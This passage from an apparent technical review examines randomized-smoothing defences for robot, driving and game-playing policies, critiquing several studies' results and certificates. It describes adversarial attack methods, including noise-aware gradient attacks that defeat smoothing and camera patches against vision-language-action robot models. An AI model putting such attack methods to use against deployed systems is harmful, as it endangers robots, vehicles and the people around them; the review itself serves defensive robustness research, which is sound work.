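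Part of this loss comes from the proof, which bounds each box separately. In the example, one could instead treat everything outside both boxes as a single event with probability 5%. An attack of norm 0.24σ can raise that probability to at most 8%, and each cluster keeps at least 40% of the outputs. Even if all the stray outputs fell into the same cluster, they would make up just under 20% of it. Both averages would therefore be safe up to about 0.24σ rather than 0.10σ.

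The rest of the loss is harder to avoid because the same number of stray outputs is a larger fraction of a smaller cluster. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that extra clusters can make the bound more conservative, so a policy with many modes may need more noise or a smaller certified radius. Their boxes also can't separate clusters with interlocking shapes, such as two half-moons.

As with the vote count for classifiers, the certifier needs a fresh sample after fitting the boxes, because boxes fitted around one sample contain a larger share of that sample than of a new one. The printed algorithm does not explicitly include this step. With 4,000 outputs and an action of three components, the bias from reusing the sample should be tiny. It could be larger for the predictions in the driving test, which consist of 40 numbers each.

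### The quadrotor test

Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that must fly through a corridor with 14 obstacles to a target region. The policy receives the quadrotor's position and velocity and outputs a mixture of two Gaussians over accelerations in three directions. From the chosen starting point, the quadrotor can pass through either of two gaps. The smoothed policies used 30 noisy copies per decision, with a noise level of 0.05 after rescaling each state variable to its normal range.

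| Policy | Crashes in 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 28 |
| α-smoothing | 48 |
| Clustered α-smoothing | 9 |

According to the abstract, clustering reduces collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing. The figure in the conclusion is 81%, which matches the drop from 48 crashes to 9.

The amount of trimming is also unclear. The listed setting of α = 0.2 leaves 18 of the 30 outputs, but a figure caption puts the number at six, which corresponds to α = 0.4. In the pillar example, α = 0.2 led to collisions in 71% of cases and α = 0.4 in 24%, so the comparison may depend heavily on which setting was used.

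Clustering probably beat the base policy by reducing the random noise that the base policy adds to every action, even after choosing a gap. Robustness to attack does not explain the result, because there was no attack in these flights. Averaging about 15 outputs from one mode cuts the noise to roughly a quarter. The quadrotor could get the same benefit without smoothing by drawing one of the two Gaussians and executing its centre, which takes a single run of the network. Without that comparison, the test shows clearly that averaging across modes is harmful, but not that clustering justifies 30 runs of the network.

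All 100 flights also began at a point where the policy has two modes. To compare the methods more widely, Figueiredo and colleagues sampled 10,000 states and measured how much each smoothed policy distorted the base policy's distribution of actions. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In states with two clear modes, the average distance was 2.49 for α-smoothing and 1.49 for clustering. The two methods performed about equally in states with one mode.

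In a second experiment, an attacker altered the quadrotor's observed state at every step, up to a fixed limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change. To find each change, the attacker took 40 gradient steps from each of three starting points and kept the result that gave the policy's next action the lowest expected value. With a limit of 0.03, or 0.6σ, the attacker could misreport the position along the 30-unit corridor by up to 0.45 units.

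Figueiredo and colleagues report that clustered smoothing maintained its performance up to a larger attack budget than either the base policy or α-smoothing. The attack had full access to each policy, but it looked only one step ahead and estimated later rewards with a network trained for the base policy. It therefore had no direct way to account for the possibility that sending a smoothed quadrotor towards one gap and then the other might cause a crash. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, could learn to do this.

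### The driving test

In the driving test, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming driver may turn left across its path or wait. A prediction model called TrajFlow estimates the other vehicle's path over the next two seconds. The car drives on if the predicted probability that the other driver will wait is above 95%. Figueiredo and colleagues compared these decisions with what human drivers had done in a driving simulator, and called a decision risky if both vehicles went.

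Of 200 cases, 7.5% were risky with a plain mean (*RS-Reg*), 16.5% with trimming (α-smoothing) and 2.5% with clustering. Averaging makes the car overconfident. If the other driver waits in 80% of the noisy predictions, the median of nine predictions will show the driver waiting 98% of the time, which is enough for the car to go. Trimming probably did worse than the plain mean because it discards the less likely manoeuvre as an outlier.

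The risk rate doesn't count unnecessary waiting, so a car that never moved would get the best possible score, zero. The test also doesn't compare the smoothed predictor with the noisy predictor before averaging. Clustering assigns each manoeuvre a probability equal to its share of the noisy predictions, so the unaveraged predictor should give nearly the same probabilities and lead to nearly the same decisions. There was no attack in this test either.

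The same reservation applies to the Wasserstein distances, which averaged 5.18 for α-smoothing, 4.70 for *RS-Reg* and 3.80 for clustering. The claim that clustering is 27% closer to the ground truth than α-smoothing comes from these figures. The "ground truth" here is the output of the noisy predictor, not the paths that people drove, so the noisy predictor would have a distance of zero.

### Clusters that change with the observation

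The guarantee holds only if the clusters are the same for the true observation and every altered version of it. Figueiredo and colleagues state this condition in a footnote and leave clusters that vary with the input to future work. Their algorithm builds the clusters from samples around one observation. A controller under attack receives only the altered observation, so it would build its clusters around that one. The attacker could then influence the boundaries between clusters as well as the outputs inside them.

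For instance, suppose a few noisy outputs lie between the left and right modes. If an attack adds enough outputs there to connect the two modes, DBSCAN may merge them into one cluster. The average would again point towards the pillar, although the outputs had changed little. The theorem doesn't cover this failure because it assumes the boundary stays in place.

An engineer can satisfy the condition by fixing the clusters in advance. For the cart, all positive actions could form one cluster and all negative actions the other. This works as long as every obstacle calls for a choice between left and right, but a robot arm may need different clusters when it reaches for a can than when it puts the can down. Alternatively, the controller can keep the clusters it built around the altered observation and use them to certify whether the true observation would probably have led to an action in the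 same boxes. But a small cluster might exist only because of the attack, so the controller shouldn't execute an action from it merely because the combined probability is high.

### Changing sides between steps

Each guarantee covers a single decision, so a series of acceptable actions can still cause a crash. If the cart alternates between +1 and −1, its actions average to zero over time and it drives into the pillar, even though every action is in a certified box.

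If the odds stay at 60/40 and the choice at each step is independent, two successive actions differ 48% of the time with clustered smoothing and 22% of the time with the median of 31 copies. At even odds, they differ 50% of the time with either method, regardless of the number of copies. A vote is also easy to attack at even odds, because the smallest perturbation in either direction changes the winner.

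A real cart's odds change as it moves. After a step to the left, the pillar appears further to the right, which makes another step to the left more likely. How quickly the odds change depends on how far each step shifts the observation relative to the noise. For the deterministic policy with a boundary at the image centre, a step that shifts the observation by σ raises the share of copies that favour the same side from 50% to 84%, while a shift of 0.1σ raises it only to 54%. With a shorter control period, the cart moves less per step, so it has more chances to switch direction near the boundary.

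The quadrotor test hardly covers this problem because the simulated quadrotor, at full acceleration, can travel from the far end of the corridor to the target region in about four steps. By comparison, a robot arm that receives ten commands a second makes 40 decisions in four seconds.

Multimodal demonstrations don't have to cause switching. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) argues that a policy will move smoothly if every demonstration is smooth, the policy learns the distribution of actions perfectly, and it has at least as much history as the demonstrator used. A path that changes sides repeatedly never occurs in the demonstrations, so the policy gives it zero probability. The argument extends informally to policies with less history, since even a short history shows whether a movement is smooth. The argument does not cover learning errors, including those caused by a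 limited number of demonstrations.

Smoothing noise weakens this argument because it also obscures the history. Suppose the policy infers the cart's direction from its last two positions, and the cart moves 0.1σ per step. The difference between two independently noisy positions has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so it points in the correct direction only 53% of the time. A policy that would have stayed on the left may no longer detect that the cart was going left. Clustered smoothing doesn't restore this information, because it chooses a new cluster at every step without regard to the previous choice.

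The controller can instead store the side it chose and stay with it until, for example, fewer than 20% of the noisy copies support it. If the copies are evenly split and the clusters are fixed, an attacker has to lower that side's share from 50% to 20%, which takes a perturbation with a norm of at least 0.84σ instead of almost zero. The drawback is that the controller reacts more slowly to real changes. If someone steps into the gap on the left, the cart may keep heading there even when only a quarter of the copies still support it. Executing a whole action chunk before choosing again also commits the cart to one side, with the same drawback.

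Another option is to execute the sampled action with the smallest total distance to the others. This avoids the artificial average, since the base policy produced the action for some noisy copy, but the action can still be a bad one. Suppose nine copies give four actions of −1, four of +1 and a single 0. The total distance from 0 to the others is 8, while the total from either −1 or +1 is 9, so the controller would choose 0 and drive the cart into the pillar. Using the median would have the same result. Counting only close neighbours avoids this, because each action of −1 or +1 has three identical neighbours and the 0 has none. The controller would then pick one of the two sides, but it would still need a memory to avoid switching between them.

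Kumar and colleagues need no combining rule, because their smoothed policy acts on a single noisy copy of the observation. The cart therefore steers at +1 or −1, as it would under the base policy. It may still switch sides between steps, but any resulting crashes lower the total reward, so their guarantee accounts for them.

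## Training policies to act on noisy observations

The guarantees described so far hold even if the base policy acts badly on noisy observations, as policies trained only on clean observations often do. Sun and colleagues tested a standard DQN agent (Q-learning with a deep neural network) that won its games of Pong 21–0. When they smoothed it with σ = 0.1, it lost almost every point, even without an attack. Its Freeway score fell from 34.0 to 22.2.

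Agents from three other training methods also scored exactly 22.2 on Freeway after smoothing, and they kept nearly the same score at every attack size. The noise had probably made them walk forward whatever the screen showed, in which case they were robust only because they ignored the traffic.

### How noise reduces performance

In a closed loop, errors caused by noise also change what the policy observes next. In the lane example, the cart's offset followed yₜ₊₁ = 0.9·yₜ + 2·dₜ, where dₜ is the steering error in degrees. If the controller acts on one noisy copy per step, and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3° to each command, the offset has a standard deviation of about 14 cm. If every demonstration stayed within 10 cm of the centre, the cart spends nearly half its time in positions that its training data never covered. The policy may steer back less reliably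 from those positions than the factor of 0.9 implies.

Averaging nine copies would cut the random error to 1° and the time outside the familiar range to about 3%. But averaging can't remove a systematic error. If noisy images make the policy steer 3° too far left on average, the cart still settles 60 cm from the centre.

Noise also removes information that training can't recover, and how much harm a given σ does depends on the task. If σ is 10 cm for a position sensor, a single reading can't reliably distinguish a centred cart from one 10 cm off. But if an object in an image covers 100 pixels of similar brightness, a network can in effect average them and reduce the noise to a tenth.

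More noise can therefore shrink a certified radius. If the policy chooses the same action for 95% of the noisy copies, doubling σ increases the radius only if that share stays above 79%.

### Adding noise during training

The simplest remedy is to train on noisy observations. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives each observation with fresh Gaussian noise added, and uses noisy observations both to act and to update its network. Wang and colleagues recommend training with the same noise level as in deployment, since a mismatch lowers the reward. Because the agent collects its own episodes, it also learns how to act in the states that the noise leads it into.

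Behaviour cloning lacks this advantage. An engineer can add noise to every recorded image and keep the demonstrated action as the target, but this doesn't change how the arm moved, so the data still contain only the states that the demonstrator visited. DAgger, a 2011 method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, addresses this by letting the trained policy act, having a teacher label each state it reaches with the right action, and adding these labelled states to the training data. In a simulator, the teacher can be an existing policy that receives the clean observation while the student receives the noisy one.

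Adding noise to observations during training does not help in every task. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a test that added noise to the observations in half of the training samples for a table-cleaning robot. The noise brought no apparent benefit, but the robot then ran on clean observations, with no attacks.

Wang and colleagues go further with CAMP, which uses an extra loss to widen the gap between the agent's highest and second-highest action values. Adding this loss directly to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate its action values, so CAMP uses two Q-networks. A reference network learns from noisy observations in the usual way, and the primary network learns to prefer the same actions while the extra loss widens the gap between its top two values.

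In CartPole with five-frame observations and σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed reward for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains on Atari games were smaller, and training on Freeway took 30 GPU hours instead of 15. CAMP works only for discrete actions.

The reason CAMP helps is less clear. The reward guarantee depends only on the actions taken, so a wider gap between action values matters only if it stops noise from changing the action. As evidence of wider gaps, Wang and colleagues report that the smallest gap in 10,000 CartPole games rose from 0 to at most 0.0002. A gap that small is negligible in a game worth up to 200 points.

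### A denoiser before a fixed policy

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) proposed placing a denoiser in front of an image classifier that a defender can't or doesn't want to retrain. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training losses. One is the average squared difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The other, the stability loss, penalizes the denoiser when the classifier labels the two images differently. On small photographs, the stability loss gave better certificates.

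For an ImageNet classifier that had never seen noise, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52%. If the defender can only query the classifier, as with a commercial image service, the defender can train the denoiser on substitute classifiers instead. This gave 31%.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, which learns to remove noise at many levels. Its training input at a given step is √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, where x is a clean image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over the steps. Dividing this input by √a gives x plus noise of standard deviation √((1 − a)/a). The defender picks the step where this standard deviation equals σ and removes all the noise in one pass. Hedayatnia and colleagues note that many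 smaller passes would be slower and let errors accumulate. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) argues that the approach scales well because good standard classifiers are easier to obtain than noise-trained ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its base classifiers this way.

The same construction works for a policy, and the guarantees apply to the denoiser and policy together. But a denoiser trained to minimize pixel error can remove details the policy needs. In Pong, a ball of four pixels fills 0.06% of an 84×84 screen, so erasing it barely changes the average pixel error but leaves the agent unable to play.

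### A smoothed DQN agent

Sun and colleagues train a denoiser for this purpose in S-DQN. They start with a Q-network that already plays well on clean screens and keep it fixed. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current screen, denoise it and take the action with the highest value, or occasionally a random action.
2. Store the clean screen, the action, the reward and the next clean screen.
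3. Draw a batch of stored steps, add fresh noise to the screens and denoise them.
4. Adjust the denoiser to reduce two errors. One is the difference between the denoised and clean screens. The other is the difference between the value of the chosen action on the denoised screen and its target, the reward plus the discounted best value on the next clean screen.

The second error trains the denoiser to preserve the ball, because losing it changes the action values. The agent also collects its data while acting on noisy screens, so the denoiser learns from states that such an agent reaches. After training, the agent passes noisy copies of the screen through the denoiser and takes a vote over the results.

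Sun and colleagues also found a flaw in the attacks that Wu and colleagues had used against smoothed agents. Those attacks computed gradients without the smoothing noise, so the resulting change to the screen could be ineffective once the agent added noise. Sun and colleagues' attack instead draws fresh noise at every gradient step and computes the gradient at the noisy screen. On Freeway, the old attack lowered S-DQN's score from 34.0 to 32.0, while the new one lowered it to 6.6. On RoadRunner, a chase game, the scores were 47,480 without an attack, 17,740 under the old attack and 0 under the new one.

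The table gives scores first without an attack and then with one that could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The smoothed agents faced the stronger attack. They used σ = 0.1, except on RoadRunner, where they used σ = 0.05.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 → −21.0 | 34.0 → 0.0 | 48,320 → 0 |
| Standard DQN, smoothed after training | −20.8 → −21.0 | 22.2 → 0.0 | 29,640 → 0 |
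| S-DQN | 20.4 → 18.4 | 34.0 → 6.6 | 47,480 → 0 |
| RadialRL | 21.0 → −21.0 | 32.6 → 21.0 | 39,620 → 620 |
| RadialRL, smoothed after training | −21.0 → −21.0 | 22.2 → 22.2 | 13,420 → 3,180 |
| S-DQN built on RadialRL | 21.0 → 20.8 | 33.0 → 32.0 | 39,380 → 13,020 |

S-DQN recovers nearly all the performance without attacks that was lost to smoothing. Its robustness depends more on the game and on the network behind the denoiser. Each attacked score is an average over only five episodes, but most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. A different attack, which trains a second agent to choose the direction of each change to the observation, reduced the RadialRL version's score on Pong to 14.0.

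The comparison with earlier work is somewhat unfair. Sun and colleagues say that earlier researchers smoothed agents only at test time, and their baselines follow that description, but Kumar and colleagues had trained their agents with noise. The closest result to a noise-trained baseline is S-DQN without its denoiser, which scored −21 on Pong, 0 on Freeway and 960 on RoadRunner. These scores don't show that training with noise fails in general, because Sun and colleagues trained S-DQN for 300,000 frames, which may be enough for a denoiser but not for learning a game from noisy screens. Wang and colleagues trained for ten million steps at similar noise levels and obtained reward guarantees on Freeway and one-round Pong.

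S-DQN also has better certificates. With 100 noisy copies per decision, the RadialRL version had certified radii of 0.104 on Pong, 0.113 on Freeway and 0.058 on RoadRunner. Subtracting a margin for sampling error limits the radius to 0.116 at σ = 0.1 and 0.058 at σ = 0.05, so the votes must have been nearly unanimous. But changing every value of an 84×84 screen by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, about 37 to 73 times the certified radii. No certificate covers the attacked scores in the table.

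Their guarantees on total reward call for more caution. For RoadRunner, they report that S-DQN would earn at least 18,001 points if an attacker could change each observation by up to 0.005 in ℓ2 norm. Over 2,500 steps, these changes can reach a combined ℓ2 norm of 5σ. If the guarantee is for the median reward, it equals a reward that only about one unattacked episode in 3.5 million falls below. They sampled only 1,000 episodes, so the reported figure is probably just the lowest reward in the sample. On Freeway, the same limit per observation gives a combined norm of only 2.5σ, so the guarantee of 28 points depends on the worst 0.6% of episodes, which a sample of 1,000 can at least roughly estimate.

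### A smoothed PPO agent

For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues train the policy and the smoothing together. Their S-PPO agent builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of well-rewarded actions in small steps. For each observation, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every action component. S-PPO works as follows:

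1. Run the network on several noisy copies of the observation.
2. For each action component, take the median of the means and the median of the standard deviations.
3. Draw the action from the Gaussian with these two values and record the reward.
4. Update the network so that this smoothed distribution favours the better actions.

In deployment, the agent executes the median of the means without the last random draw. The smoothed policy collects the training episodes, so the network learns in the states that this policy visits.

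S-PPO has no denoiser because, according to Sun and colleagues, PPO agents tolerate noise better than DQN agents. But that difference could come from either the algorithm or the task, because in their tests the PPO agents controlled simulated robots from a short list of measurements, while the DQN agents played games from images.

On Walker, a two-legged robot, standard PPO scored 4,301 without an attack and 275 under the most damaging of four attacks. Smoothing after training changed these scores to 3,582 and 401, while S-PPO scored 4,552 and 944. The best results came from combining S-PPO with a penalty on changes in the action probabilities, taken from the 2020 work on state-adversarial decision processes. The combination scored 4,566 and 4,026, compared with 4,329 and 718 for the penalty alone. The gain was smaller on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the worst score rose from 1,087 to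 1,523.

Results in reinforcement learning vary between training runs, so Sun and colleagues trained each type of agent 15 times and reported a median one. They ran the two strongest attacks only on that agent because those attacks require a lot of computation. On Humanoid, a more complex robot, S-PPO raised the reward without an attack from 4,913 to 6,956, but the strongest attack still cut it to 265.

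### Choosing the noise level

Training reduces the price of noise but doesn't abolish it. Sun and colleagues trained S-DQN on a standard Q-network at four noise levels and attacked each agent:

| σ | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, attack of 0.03 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, attack of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 45,180 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 47,480 | 3,460 |
| 0.10 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 39,200 | 11,160 |
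| 0.15 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 16,860 | 11,160 |

On Freeway, noise up to σ = 0.10 does not lower the agent's ordinary score. At σ = 0.15, the agent loses over a fifth of that score and does slightly worse under the smaller attack, but it scores 20.2 under the larger attack of 0.05, compared with 6.6 at σ = 0.10. The best noise level therefore depends on the attack the engineer expects. On RoadRunner, the ordinary score starts to fall at a lower noise level, and at σ = 0.15 it is nearly two thirds below its best.

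The pattern is less regular for S-PPO. As σ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward without an attack fell from 4,798 to 4,207 on Walker but rose from 3,392 to 3,642 on Hopper.

### Training with smoothing and deploying without it

Smoothing can also serve only as a training aid. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses it this way for teams of four simulated robots that share an 8×8 grid. Each robot has 64 steps to reach its goal and sees only the 5×5 cells around it, as 75 binary values that mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. All the robots use the same network, so a weakness in it affects the whole team.

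The first stage, Adv-PPO, makes four changes to PPO training:

1. It replaces 30% of the observations with altered ones, computed to fool a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attack instead followed the current policy, the policy stopped exploring.
2. It penalizes the policy for changing its action probabilities at the worst nearby observation that a short search can find.
3. It adds a similar penalty for a random nearby observation.
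4. It keeps the version of the policy that does best under attack, which is usually not the one with the highest ordinary success.

The second stage fine-tunes this policy with a penalty term called MACER. For each observation, it draws four noisy copies with σ = 0.10, estimates the certified radius from the vote and penalizes any shortfall below 0.20. The penalty applies only if the winning action matches the action for the clean observation. Its weight has to be small, because the policy can most easily enlarge the radius by putting all its probability on one action everywhere, which ends exploration.

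Ahmed tested the policies without smoothing under 21 conditions, each an attack or a type of sensor noise at a given strength. The figures are the share of robots that reached their goals, except in the last column, which gives the average certified radius each policy would have if smoothed.

| Training | No attack | Mean of 21 tests | Worst test | Radius if smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
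| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO + MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO + MACER by distillation | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

In the last row, a new policy learned from episodes played by the Adv-PPO policy instead of its own. Ahmed explains its collapse in the same way as the failures of behaviour cloning, saying that the new policy reached states that the old one had never visited. The new policy still has the largest radius, close to the maximum of 0.22 possible with Ahmed's 500 samples, so the votes were almost unanimous at nearly every observation, even though the chosen action was often wrong.

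MACER's own contribution is uncertain. It barely changed the average radius, which it is meant to increase. The second stage also included more training on attacked observations and a stronger incentive to explore, and Ahmed doesn't report a run with these changes but without MACER.

The worst-case figures may also be too high. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% for plain PPO to a one-step gradient attack of size 0.20. A ten-step attack of the same size, repeated from five starting points, left that policy at 72.5%. A longer search should normally do at least as much damage, so the ten-step attack probably missed changes that do much more damage.

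When Ahmed smoothed the policies with σ = 0.10, success without an attack fell to about 65% for all of them, so Ahmed deploys the unsmoothed policy. Noise of this size moves a value of 0 or 1 past the midpoint less than once in three million draws, so it can't have hidden much information. Rounding each value to the nearest whole number would recover the clean observation almost every time. It would also undo any attack that changes values by less than 0.5, including the gradient attacks of 0.20 and 0.30. Ahmed excludes such preprocessing to study training alone, but the low success after smoothing is then a fault of these policies, not an unavoidable effect of noise.

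### Why the certificate doesn't cover the unsmoothed policy

A smoothed policy runs the network on many noisy copies of an observation and takes the most common action, whereas the deployed policy runs once, on the exact observation it receives. The certificate depends on the share of noisy copies that lead to each action, so it doesn't limit what the network does on any single observation.

For example, suppose the observation is a single number whose true value is 0. The policy answers "left" for every number except those between 0.149 and 0.151, where it answers "right". With σ = 0.1, only 0.26% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so the smoothed policy answers "left" with a certified radius of 0.28. If an attacker shifts the number by 0.15, which is within this radius, the smoothed policy still answers "left", while the unsmoothed policy answers "right".

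Neural networks do have such weak points. For example, when Kalra and colleagues attacked Diffusion Policy, it withstood random patterns but failed under a computed pattern of the same size.

Guarantees on total reward have the same limit. The bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) depends on the noise the agent adds while it acts. Without that noise, σ is zero and the guaranteed probability falls to zero for any attack, however much noise the agent was trained with. Ahmed therefore uses the radius only to compare training methods and relies on attack tests for the deployed policy.

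The certificate would have offered little protection in this case anyway, because a change of 0.20 in all 75 values has an ℓ2 norm of 1.73, about twelve times the best policy's average certified radius.

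## Tests of smoothed policies under attack

A certificate can understate how well a smoothed policy resists attack, and a test can overstate it if the tester missed a stronger attack. Both problems are severe for policies that act on camera images, because their certified radii are tiny and few tests have been published.

### Five cloned policies with and without smoothing

The first version of the robot-arm study, by Patil and colleagues, tested smoothing on Vanilla BC, LSTM-GMM, Implicit BC, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT. The attacker computed a new change each time the policy ran, instead of adding one universal pattern to every frame. Each attack took 40 gradient steps of 0.005 and kept every colour value within 16/256 (0.0625) of the original. The steps add up to 0.2, which is enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

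The defence averaged the policy's outputs over 100 noisy copies of each observation. The noise level was σ = 0.1 on Lift and σ = 0.05 on Push-T, the block-pushing task. Patil and colleagues chose these values in validation runs to preserve performance when there was no attack. They mention real-time use in their list of contributions but report no timings.

The table gives success rates on Lift under attack.

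| Policy | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Implicit BC | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| VQ-BeT | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Smoothing removed almost all the damage to Diffusion Policy and much of the damage to VQ-BeT. Vanilla BC gained only 0.04, and even with 150 runs per figure, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. On Push-T, only Implicit BC improved clearly, from 0.38 to 0.50.

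The attack, which computed a new change at every step, seems to have been weak because it left unsmoothed Vanilla BC with a success rate of 0.48 on Lift. In the current version of the study, a universal pattern with the same limit cut Vanilla BC's success rate on Lift to 0.07. An attacker who computes a new change at every step could reuse that pattern, so the strongest such attack does at least as much damage. The two versions of the study may have used different trained policies, which could account for part of the difference.

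The attacker's short-sightedness may account for more of it, because each change aims only to make the next action as wrong as possible. Successive errors can point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas a fixed pattern is more likely to push the arm the same way every time. In the lane example, where the cart removes a tenth of its offset at each step, a constant steering error of D degrees moves the cart up to 20D centimetres off centre. An error of the same size that alternates between left and right moves it only about D centimetres.

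The current version, by Kalra and colleagues, leaves out the smoothing test and lists input randomization, the family of defences that includes smoothing, as future work. The results above therefore come only from an earlier version.

### Why some policies gained and others didn't

Patil and colleagues attribute the poor results on Push-T to averaging across action modes. This is plausible for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, since the robot can often push the block from more than one side. But Vanilla BC outputs a single action for each observation, so it has no modes of its own to average, and it didn't benefit from smoothing either. Implicit BC can represent several modes, so averaging should have hurt it, yet it was the only policy that clearly benefited.

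Mode averaging also does not explain LSTM-GMM's result on Lift. If the good actions on Lift formed separate clusters, averaging should have hurt Diffusion Policy too, but Diffusion Policy succeeded in 98% of attacked runs.

Too little noise on Push-T could explain part of the difference between the tasks. On Push-T, σ was smaller than the largest change the attacker could make to a colour value, while on Lift it was larger. Repeating the Lift test with σ = 0.05 would show how much of the gain depends on the noise level.

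Alternatively, the attack may affect all the noisy copies in the same way. If a policy's output were a linear function of the image, its mean output over the noise would equal its output for the attacked image, and smoothing would change nothing. Averaging helps only if the noise moves many copies out of the region where the attack works. An attack may instead push a policy so far that all 100 copies return nearly the same wrong action. This would fit the results for Vanilla BC on both tasks and LSTM-GMM on Lift.

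LSTM-GMM may also perform poorly under the smoothing noise. When Kalra and colleagues added a random pattern to the images on Lift, its success rate fell from 0.95 to 0.41, though with wide variation between runs. The success rates of the other four policies did not fall. The random pattern had a standard deviation of about 0.036 per colour value, roughly a third of that of the smoothing noise. The comparison is imperfect because the pattern stayed fixed, whereas smoothing draws fresh noise for each copy and averages the results. Still, Patil and colleagues used one σ per task for all five policies, and it may not have suited each of them.

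The outputs for the individual copies would help distinguish these explanations. If they form two clusters under attack, averaging is mixing modes. If they agree on a wrong action, the attack has saturated the policy. If they are poor even without an attack, the noise is too strong.

The defender averages over both Diffusion Policy's random sampling and the image noise, and either could be responsible for the policy's large gain. A control experiment that averages 100 outputs for the same attacked image, with σ = 0, would isolate the effect of sampling. If most of the gain remained, the image noise would have contributed little.

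### Attackers who know about the noise

The attacks in these tests apparently didn't account for the smoothing. They computed gradients through the base policy without averaging over smoothing noise, so they searched for changes that would fool the policy on one exact image. The defence then ran the policy on 100 different images.

Testing a smoothed policy only with attacks designed for the base policy can overstate the benefit of smoothing. Suppose an attacker can add one of two patterns to a car's camera image. Pattern A changes the base policy's steering command by 10° on the exact image but fails on most noisy copies, so it changes the smoothed command by only 0.5°. Pattern B changes the command by 3° with or without noise. An attacker who studies only the base policy picks A, and smoothing appears to reduce the error from 10° to 0.5°. An attacker who studies the smoothed policy picks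 B and causes an error of 3°. Smoothing still helps, but it reduces the largest error from 10° to 3°.

To find patterns like B, an attacker adds noise to the altered observation and computes how the policy's loss changes with each pixel. The attacker repeats this for many noise draws and moves the observation in the average direction. If the policy samples its actions at random, the attacker must also average over that randomness. The attacker needs to know only the distribution of the defender's noise, not the actual draws, and a defender should assume that the distribution is known.

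Sun and colleagues measured the difference on game-playing agents. An ordinary gradient attack lowered the reward of their smoothed S-DQN agent by 23.6% on average over three games, while an attack that added fresh noise at each gradient step lowered it by 61.8%. Accounting for the noise made less difference for PA-AD, the attack that trains a second agent: the reduction in reward rose from 48.1% to 55.4%.

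In each game, the noise-aware gradient attack did at least as much damage to this agent as any of the others. On Freeway, the agent scored 6.6 points under this attack, compared with 13.0 under the noise-aware PA-AD. But PA-AD was the stronger attack on the version of S-DQN built on RadialRL, whose average normalized reward was 0.735 under the gradient attack and 0.669 under PA-AD. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have overestimated that agent's robustness.

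For PPO agents, which controlled simulated walking robots, Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks with and without noise. So a noise-unaware attack does not always overstate robustness, but a tester can't know in advance whether it will and has to run both.

In the same experiments, smoothing without retraining looks less effective than in the Lift test. Sun and colleagues took six types of PPO agent and smoothed them after training. They scaled the rewards to average them over two robots, and recorded the lowest average under four attacks, including attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the six types, this worst-case reward was 0.21 both before and after smoothing. It rose slightly for four types and fell for the other two, and the largest change was a drop of 0.06. These agents receive short lists of measurements instead of images, so the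 result doesn't refute the gain on Lift, but it suggests that stronger attacks could remove much of it.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed agents with noise-aware methods. Their attacker drew a set of noise vectors and kept them fixed while optimizing each change to an observation. It also knew the noise the agent had added to earlier frames. They judged the attack unsuccessful compared with the guaranteed reward. They suggest this is partly because their agent acts on a single noisy observation, whereas a smoothed classifier estimates an average.

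If an attacker lowers the share of copies that favour the right action from 51% to 49%, an agent that takes an exact vote will always choose wrongly, while an agent that acts on a single copy will choose wrongly only two percentage points more often. The failed attack is therefore weak evidence about agents that average or vote.

Defences that don't use noise have the same problem if the attacker targets the wrong policy. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on simulated robot-arm tasks. The attacker placed a patch in each of the robot's two camera views. One defence, adversarial fine-tuning, retrains the part of the model that processes images on attacked images.

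The table gives success rates on the group of longer tasks, each measured over 500 episodes. The fixed patches were the best the attacker's search found against the undefended model. The recomputed patches were optimized against each defended model with the same number of optimization steps.

| Defence | Fixed patches | Recomputed patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.2% | 43.8% |
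| Updates transferred from other tasks | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Adversarial fine-tuning improves success by 75 percentage points against fixed patches but by 34 points against recomputed patches, where it no longer outperforms the transferred updates. Even these tests may be too easy, because the attacker optimized the patches for each of the two cameras separately before using them together.

A defence may also work against only one kind of attack. In another test, adversarial fine-tuning gave the related model OpenVLA a success rate of 60.4% against the patches used in training, but 2.8% against a different patch attack, which disrupts the model's attention.

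### Predicting the paths of other vehicles

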